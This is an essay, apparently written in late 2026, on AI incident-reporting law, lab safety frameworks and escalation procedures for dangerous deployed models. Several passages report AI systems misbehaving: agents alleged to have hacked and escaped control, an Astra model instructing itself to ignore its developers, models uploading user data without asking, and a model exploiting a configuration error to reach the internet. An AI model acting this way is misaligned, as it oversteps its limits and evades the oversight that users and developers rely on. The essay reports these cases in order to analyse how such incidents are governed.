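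This may be why California's attorney general had to use subpoenas to ask how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of holding back "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports on what happened. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI reported under SB 53 because the law, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report, starting in 2027.

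The report can be short. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A lab doesn't have to tell the state what it has done about the danger.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state could therefore learn of a test result showing a dangerous capability even if nothing has gone wrong. The law has no equivalent requirement for a model the public is already using. The developer must publish a report when it releases that model, and another only when it releases a new or substantially modified version.

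SB 53 also doesn't specify how safe a model must be. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" but asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A large developer must then follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A promise in that framework to withdraw dangerous models would therefore be legally binding, but only on the developer that made it.

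### New York's shorter deadline

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

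The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. A lab that failed to report ten incidents would risk at most $10 million in penalties in California and $28 million in New York. Under the RAISE Act, only the state can sue, not injured people (IRMI).

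How strict a 72-hour deadline is depends heavily on when the 72 hours begin. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted from when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that by the time Hochul signed the bill, the plan was to count from when the company had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. This has the same weakness as the American rule for car defects, because a company can put off the determination. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and could fix this by limiting how long an investigation may take.

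The June 2025 bill also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the closest either state came to requiring developers to withdraw such a model, but the amendments removed it.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, without undue delay. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for an initial report:

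| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European rules require only a reasonable suspicion that the company's model was the cause, which is much closer to the rules for medical devices than to New York's rule. They also cover far smaller harms than the American state laws do, since one death counts. If a chatbot helped drive a user to suicide, its maker might have to report the death in Europe but not in California under SB 53. The European report must also state what the company has done or intends to do about the incident.

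The Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the Act binds every company that supplies such a model in the EU, and a company that hasn't signed the Code has to show that it complies in some other way.

The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and can fine a company that refuses. For Meta, a fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion. Companies that sign the Code also commit to proceed with a model only while its risks are acceptable, and to take measures that include withdrawal and recall if they no longer are. This is the only one of the three regimes in which a bad test result could lead to a demand that a lab withdraw a model that has harmed no one. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

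### American routes to withdrawal

American authorities can still force a model offline by other means. The federal government did so with Fable 5 in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. A state could also ask a court to do so. California's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the first page of the California Attorney General's complaint, and asks for "abatement", an order to end the nuisance. In principle, a court could use public nuisance law to order a lab to stop supplying a model, but a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with a rapidly growing danger.

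Three proposals in Congress would change this, but none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

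### OpenAI's two frameworks

State law makes so much depend on the labs' own policies that the wording of those policies matters. OpenAI has two such policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) sets out its own approach to the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 28, 2026) explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU.

The *Preparedness Framework* applies to any "new or updated deployment" that might reach a danger threshold. That includes updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and big changes in how people can use a model, such as the release of its weights. The framework doesn't clearly cover a model that hasn't changed but turns out to be more dangerous than OpenAI thought. Under the nearest provision, if OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the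 information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group tries to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so it would normally prefer restricting a model to withdrawing it, which is right if the restriction works.

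OpenAI doesn't promise in either document to withdraw a released model. It does say that "we do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If "deploy" includes keeping a hosted model online, this commitment covers models already in use, and OpenAI would have to fix the problem or take the model offline. If it means only the initial launch, the commitment no longer applies after release. The first reading fits how hosted models work, but most of the surrounding text is about decisions before launch.

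The *Preparedness Framework* also has an exception for a rival's conduct, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues highlight its conditions in their comparison of company policies. One demanding condition is that OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable safeguards.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI will update the risk report it prepares for European regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Those grounds could include a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but sees no need to if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month.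 In the second half of 2026 OpenAI has released a new flagship about every two months, so a successor is less than a month away roughly half the time, and the old model may well stay in use after it arrives.

OpenAI has been much more exact about models it hasn't released. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and work pauses automatically if such a model reaches the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no comparable deadline for a model the public is using. The difference is partly justified because pausing research doesn't cut off any customers, but a lab could at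 least set a deadline for deciding what to do.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, and by then it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. The 2025 version did have a cautious default, which was to "halt further development" of a model at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

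### How the other labs' policies compare

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment plans. Those conditions apply before launch, and the frameworks include much less about what happens afterwards.

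The table sets OpenAI's framework beside the versions of four other companies' policies that METR compared.

| | What prompts a new assessment after release | Who decides | Is withdrawal promised? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Large changes to the model or its use, or evidence that safeguards are failing | Top leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
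| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Six months of accumulated improvements in training and prompting | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if quicker measures can't control the risk | May lower safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Monitoring that casts doubt on the case for the model's safety | A corporate governance body | No, though it may put deployment on hold | May depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures |
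| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | No set schedule after release | A leadership team | No | Counts only threats that the AI would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI (August 2025) | No set schedule | Staff assigned to each risk | A temporary shutdown, if running the system would make a catastrophe materially more likely | Lists procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest promise. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending certain requests to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold. A calculation of expected harm would lead to roughly the same approach of restricting a model first and withdrawing it only if the restriction fails.

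But Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to hold back unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, and relies more on risk reports published every few months. Anthropic reasoned that one careful company achieves little by pausing while its rivals continue. This argument has some force for training new models, but it is weaker for a released model with a known fault, because withdrawing that model directly protects the people using it.

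Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the threshold only if it "uniquely" enables an attack. It doesn't if another company's model or an ordinary search engine could help the attacker just as much. Meta therefore needs no separate exception for a rival's conduct and, unlike OpenAI, wouldn't have to announce that it was using one.

xAI's framework is vague in most respects, yet it is one of the two that mention taking a running system offline. Its condition is a hard one to meet, because somebody at the company has to judge that keeping the system running would make a catastrophe more likely.

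### A model that fails a test two months after launch

Suppose a lab releases a model on March 1, after tests put it just below the lab's danger threshold for biological weapons. On May 1 the lab's researchers try a better way of prompting the unchanged model and find that it gives beginners real help in making a known pathogen, though nobody has been harmed.

The first row of the next table describes this case. The other rows change the facts to show how much the duty to report depends on them.

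| What the lab finds | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the new test, and nobody is harmed | No incident report | An updated risk report |
| The model hid its actions from the lab's monitors in ordinary use | An incident report, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | An updated risk report, plus an incident report if serious harm followed |
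| A user poisoned one person with the model's help | No incident report | An incident report within 10 days |
| An attack made with the model's help killed 60 people | An incident report within 15 days or 72 hours | An incident report within 10 days |

In the original case, the American states would not learn of the result unless the lab had promised in its framework to tell them or the result appeared in a summary about internal use. SB 53 would still forbid the lab from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. If the lab kept telling customers in June that the model was below the threshold, it could break the law even though that was true in March.

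The labs would respond differently under their policies. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the lab would have to restrict the model promptly, and withdraw it if the restrictions failed. Google DeepMind would revise its safety case and submit it to the governance body. At OpenAI, staff could argue that the finding undermines the basis for accepting the model's risks, which would lead to a new assessment and an updated report. Meta would consider whether the model gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. xAI would have to decide whether leaving the model running made a catastrophe materially more likely, and might reasonably conclude that it did.

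All five companies would probably strengthen the safeguards, and each would make the decision internally. None of the policies commits the company to warning users or gives a number of days for completing the new assessment. Only Anthropic's old policy has a firm rule for the meantime, so at the other four companies the model could stay online unchanged while staff checked the result. If the lab had published the weights on March 1, even a promise to withdraw the model would do very little by May.

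O'Brien and colleagues wrote their 2023 framework for cases where precautions before release fall short, but the labs have since planned for the launch in far more detail than for what follows it. Some people have thought this gap matters little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post criticizing the 2025 version, treats misuse for biological or cyber attacks as relatively low-stakes when a model runs on the lab's own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the lab can then "undeploy" the model. That may be right for hacking, where small attacks are common, but it is less convincing for biology, where the first serious misuse could be a disaster. The argument also assumes that the lab would act, which OpenAI hasn't promised to do.

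### Reporting more than the law requires

OpenAI now publishes some incidents that no statute clearly covers. It disclosed six on September 16, 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family had written instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. In another, models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.

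The company also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a simple case and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Cases that involve other companies can take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Any employee may flag a case, and the policy favours publication even when it is unclear how much an incident matters.

Six business days is shorter than California's 15 days, while 12 business days is slightly longer, and the public sees the result. Under either deadline, OpenAI would have disclosed the six incidents much sooner. The earliest took place the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. But OpenAI decides which cases are simple, and no authority can fine it for missing its own deadline unless the broken promise amounts to deception. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that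 the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

### Do precise promises invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers have a reason to keep these policies vague. If a lab promises to restrict a dangerous model within 48 hours and takes 72, a prosecutor can use the dates to prove that it broke its promise. It is hard to prove that a lab broke a promise to respond "as appropriate", a phrase repeated in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

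Labs risk being sued over what they tell the public about safety. Florida has sued OpenAI under its deceptive practices law, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe". California alleges that OpenAI wrongly assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Neither state has proved its case.

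In both cases, however, the states are attacking broad reassurances. One bad incident is enough to contradict a claim that a product is safe or that oversight is constant. If a lab instead promises to pause a model within two days of a failed test, it keeps that promise by pausing on time, however many incidents occur. A precise promise is also easier to keep because staff know what they have to do. And SB 53 doesn't punish honest mistakes about risk if they were reasonable, since its ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

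Unclear wording in a lab's policy can cause legal trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combine strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. The text supports either reading, because it lists safeguards against misbehaving models as a requirement at the High level for cybersecurity but discusses long-range autonomy in the column beside it.

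The lawyers' argument about incentives is still correct, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but not for writing one with little in it. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and says the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. The exception for rivals and the instruction to halt development at the Critical level are both in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI broke one of those commitments, California would find it harder to seek a penalty under SB 53, although it could still sue for deception.

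A lab can also weaken a promise before it has to keep it. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it opens such changes to criticism by requiring large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

The penalties under SB 53 are too small to explain much of the vagueness, since $1 million is trivial for these companies. Shareholder suits and suits under general consumer law are more expensive. Legislators could remove most of the advantage of vagueness by requiring every framework to answer the same few questions, such as how many days the lab has to reassess a released model and what happens to the model in the meantime. A lab that gave a precise answer would then face no more legal risk than its competitors. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to do some of this through its rules, and the act takes effect in less than a month.

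## Who should hear the evidence, who should decide, and how fast

Most labs' policies name someone who decides what happens to a dangerous model. They give much less detail on how an engineer's concern reaches that person or how soon that person must respond. An escalation procedure should specify both. A complete procedure would include a record of the concern, a first judgement by someone who isn't responsible for the product, a deadline, a named person who can restrict the model immediately, review by the board, notice to outsiders, and a written reason whenever the company rejects a warning. Other industries have tried most of these measures, though the evidence that they work is uneven.

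### An early proposal for AI labs

O'Brien and colleagues based their 2023 proposal on cybersecurity, where companies expect break-ins and rehearse for them. Their process has four stages. First, the lab prepares by listing the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, choosing a trigger for each, and writing down who will do what. Second, staff monitor for the triggers and sort the alarms into real incidents, approved activity such as a planned security test, and false alarms. Third, if the incident is real, the lab restricts the model, tells the authorities and moves customers to a fallback. Fourth, it repairs the model, restores service and corrects its plan.

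In one example, evidence emerges that somebody has used a lab's model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The lab calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to a list of safety-critical customers. Everyone else gets the previous generation of the model until the lab has fixed the problem.

They suggest giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock. They also want automatic responses where people would be too slow, a way for staff to act when no preset trigger has fired, and substitutes for senior people who can't be reached. But they explicitly leave open how a lab should divide the authority to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the part managers are most likely to fight over.

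Labs have since adopted parts of this, but without deadlines for models in public use. OpenAI's automated detectors and its 30-minute rule for research systems closely resemble the monitoring stage, and Anthropic used a fallback when it sent Fable 5's blocked requests to an older model.

### Recording the concern

At GM, staff took no notes at safety meetings, and a changed part kept its old part number. A useful record therefore needs a date, a description of what the reporter saw, and the exact version of the model. It should also reach someone outside the reporter's chain of command.

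Aviation has the longest experience with deciding who should hear evidence of danger. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance to descend and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

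The FAA started a reporting scheme the next year and soon realised that pilots wouldn't confide in an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the scheme since 1976. Its analysts remove names before they add a report to the database. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

People have sent in more than two million reports, so the promise of confidentiality does persuade them to write. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. AI has no equivalent body that collects concerns from every lab, removes the names and warns the others. One could be useful, since labs train their models in similar ways and the models probably share many faults.

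GM's reforms after the ignition recall were more ordinary. In 2014 it launched Speak Up for Safety, a programme for employees to report possible defects. It also appointed a head of global vehicle safety and added 35 safety investigators. The programme addressed employees' fear of retaliation. One employee who had worked on the Cobalt told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push safety issues because he believed GM had forced his predecessor out for doing so.

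GM recalled about 30 million vehicles in 2014, far more than in a normal year, so it had lowered its threshold for acting. But Congress, prosecutors and the regulator were watching, and the 2015 settlement put an independent monitor over its safety procedures for three years. It's impossible to tell how much the programme would have achieved without this outside scrutiny.

### A first judgement from outside the product team

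In Staw's experiment, students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, which is a good reason not to let the manager who launched a model judge the first warning about it. Clinical trials deal with this problem by having a monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians compare the treatment groups while the trial runs. The sponsoring company and the doctors treating the patients, who have the most at stake, usually can't see the comparison. The board can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor formally makes the decision.

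In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. A government-funded trial tested this, and in April 1989 its board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Both drugs were already on the market, but doctors hadn't noticed the danger because heart patients often die anyway. A chatbot maker may similarly not notice extra harm among users who were already unwell.

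Companies can act quickly on a safety monitoring board's advice. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug, but stopped developing it on December 2, 2006, the same day it learned that the board had recommended stopping. By then, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group.

However, a board's value depends on its independence. The board for VIGOR, the first large Vioxx trial, saw more heart problems in the Vioxx group and let the trial continue. Documents from the lawsuits later showed that the board's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of stock in Merck, which made Vioxx. Owning the stock made the decision much harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that money affected it.

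A lab can't wait for an outside committee every time an alert goes off. An employee can make the first judgement, as long as neither their boss nor their bonus depends on the launch.

### A deadline, and someone who can act before it

GM committees considered the faulty ignition switch for years without anyone being responsible for a decision. A deadline prevents this kind of delay only if its expiry triggers an action, such as restricting the model until the reviewer can rule out the danger.

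O'Brien and colleagues cite the Covid vaccine trials of 2020, where companies paused after a single participant fell ill. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial on October 12 and announced 11 days later that it would resume, because its board had found no clear cause. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks, and in a pandemic these delays can lead to more deaths.

The Johnson & Johnson participant was a 25-year-old man with a blood clot in the brain. By April 2021, doctors had reported six women with similar clots and low platelet counts among nearly seven million Americans who had received the vaccine. The health agencies recommended a pause on April 13 and lifted it ten days later, with a new warning. By then the man's case also appeared to be the same rare disorder. Resuming the trial in October 2020 was still reasonable, because one case proves very little. But the record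 of his case helped researchers interpret the later ones.

Factories show how to give junior staff the power to act. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull the Andon cord, which summons a team leader. If they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of the workstation, the line stops. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Amazon has copied the idea and lets customer service staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

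Installing a cord doesn't ensure that workers will pull it. In a comparison from about 2007, workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant reportedly pulled theirs 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant pulled theirs twice a week. Ford's plant is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many faults.

A lab could keep one person on duty at all hours who can restrict a model without approval, and require two people to lift the restriction. Withdrawing a whole model is more disruptive, so someone more senior should normally make that decision, with a substitute for when that person can't be reached.

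### The board, outsiders and a written answer

Bad news can fail to reach a company's leaders even when it is public. Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, describe GM's Corvair, a car that tended to spin off the road. By October 1965 the company faced more than 100 lawsuits over it, yet the president who had overseen its introduction seemed unaware of the problem.

Boards meet too rarely to respond to an emergency. They should instead review restrictions after they begin, along with the serious warnings that managers rejected. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give officers and directors a summary of anonymous staff concerns at least every quarter. Quarterly summaries are frequent enough to spot a pattern but much too slow for a model that is hurting people this week, so one director should hear about any emergency restriction within a day.

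Telling the board does not guarantee action, as OpenAI staff found when they took their security complaints there. A duty to answer warnings in writing would help. Whoever rejects a warning should explain why and state what new evidence would reopen the case. These written answers would also make it easier to recheck old cases when a lab changes its threshold, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

Outsiders need to hear the evidence when they can act on it. The TWA crew could have used United's warning, and a hospital that has built software on a faulty model can switch to something else.

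### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Outside evaluators can protect a company against what OpenAI calls "self-confirmation".

Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto what METR publishes, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

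METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

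Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned against relying on opaque judgement. She argued that talk of auditing was premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task.

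| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by rewards | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions, and no use of staff remarks unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
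| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Redactions, and no results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

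The rules about talking to staff are the most worrying part. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Even so, an engineer who wants to report a manager confidentially can't safely use this route.

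By December 4, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could keep it from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, shares a research centre and social ties with people at the labs (as METR discloses), and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Amodei had compared the assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges wrote this before METR's team started working inside Anthropic. METR's openness about the redactions counts against the suspicion that it would simply protect the company, but his point about authority still holds.

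None of these assessors can restrict a model, and OpenAI's four focus on training and internal use. They are more like auditors than an emergency service. Transluce comes closest to fitting an escalation procedure because it takes no payment from OpenAI, can raise disputes with the board's Safety and Security Committee, and will give that committee its unredacted findings.

### What protects staff who speak up

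Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred AI developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

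This leaves out most of a lab's staff. A customer support worker who notices a pattern of dangerous advice isn't covered, nor are reports of dangers too small to count as catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but keeping a dangerous model online may not violate any law. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and former staff.

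A dispute at OpenAI shows what may happen outside these limits. The company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The firings became public on October 1, according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

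In an open letter, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired denied mishandling anything sensitive and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising concerns.

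Outsiders can't tell who is right. But SB 53 doesn't list nonprofits among the people an employee may warn, so it probably wouldn't protect even a well-founded warning to a safety organisation. The firings may also discourage colleagues who have done nothing similar, as the fate of that GM employee's predecessor did.

### Alarms, context, leaks and lawyers

A large lab can easily staff an open channel, even if most concerns turn out to be unfounded. O'Brien and colleagues worry about alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts are false. Suppose staff file 200 concerns a week, of which two are serious. A first reader spends 20 minutes on each, passes on 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 10% of the rest. The reading takes about 67 hours and leaves about 22 cases, of which roughly one in 12 is serious. If each takes a day to investigate, six or seven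 people can do all the work. Missed concerns are a bigger problem than false alarms. The first reader would still reject about ten serious concerns a year, so somebody should recheck a sample of the rejections.

People outside the product team will also make mistakes because they lack context. A duty officer might block a function without knowing that a hospital depends on it. The product team should therefore be able to add facts to the record immediately, and the lab should keep a list of customers who need a fallback. But the product team should not have a veto, since at GM the engineers with the most context had also chosen the label that made stalling sound harmless.

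Leaks are a fair worry when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But limiting every report to a few people would bring back the problem of different teams each knowing only part of the danger. A lab could let all its safety staff search short summaries and restrict the technical details to those who need them. Employees will probably also leak less if they see that the internal channel works.

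Lawyers reasonably warn staff against careless speculation in writing, but their advice can backfire. GM's attempt to hide the author of a memo did the company more harm than the memo had done alone. Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, wrote the memo in 1973 and put a value on deaths in fuel-tank fires. Jennings and Trautman report that GM long defended itself by saying that Ivey's thinking was his own and didn't reflect company policy. But in 1981 one of its lawyers had written that GM would never want plaintiffs in such a case to know who Ivey was. That note came out during a Florida lawsuit in 1998 and ended the defence, and the jury awarded $33 million to the family of a 13-year-old boy.

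A good form records what the person saw, when, and in which version of the model, and leaves legal conclusions to a separate document. Legislators could go further and protect employees from punishment for honest mistakes they report, as aviation does. They should be wary of shielding the company, because injured people need those records to prove their case.

### One concern, hour by hour

Suppose a support worker notices something odd on a Tuesday morning, a week after a lab updated its chatbot. The details in the table are invented.

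| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The worker finds three chats in which the model told people with slurred speech to rest and see a doctor tomorrow. Those are signs of a stroke. The worker files the chats with the model's version number. |
| Hour 1 | A reviewer from outside the product team can't rule out a fault and sets a deadline of hour 8 for a judgement. |
| Hour 2 | The duty officer sends all health questions to the previous version while staff run a test. The product manager adds that two of the three users often joke with the chatbot. |
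| Hour 6 | Staff have given both versions 400 descriptions of strokes. The old version failed to recommend an ambulance 4 times and the new one 36 times. |
| Hour 7 | The reviewer confirms the fault. The duty officer keeps the restriction and tells the chief executive, a director, and the companies that build on the model. |
| Hour 24 | A search of the week's chats finds 50 users who got the bad advice, and the lab messages them. One user's sister replies that he died on Sunday. |
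| Hour 26 | The lab's lawyers start the ten-day clock for a European incident report. |
| Hour 72 | The board's safety committee reviews the case and asks why the tests before release didn't cover strokes. |
| Day 6 | A retrained version fails 3 of the 400 descriptions. The reviewer and the duty officer both sign, and the restriction ends. |

The duty officer switched health questions to an older version at hour 2, based on three chats and before anyone knew whether the fault was real. The expected-harm rule supports this because users lose little from the switch, so even a small chance of a fault is reason enough to make it. Rolling back the whole model at that point would have been harder to justify.

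If the new version had failed only five times at hour 6, the difference from the old one could easily have been due to chance. The reviewer would then have lifted the restriction with the duty officer and sent the support worker a written explanation that named the test and the result. The three chats would have stayed on file under that version number, and a fourth complaint about a stroke would have reopened the case.
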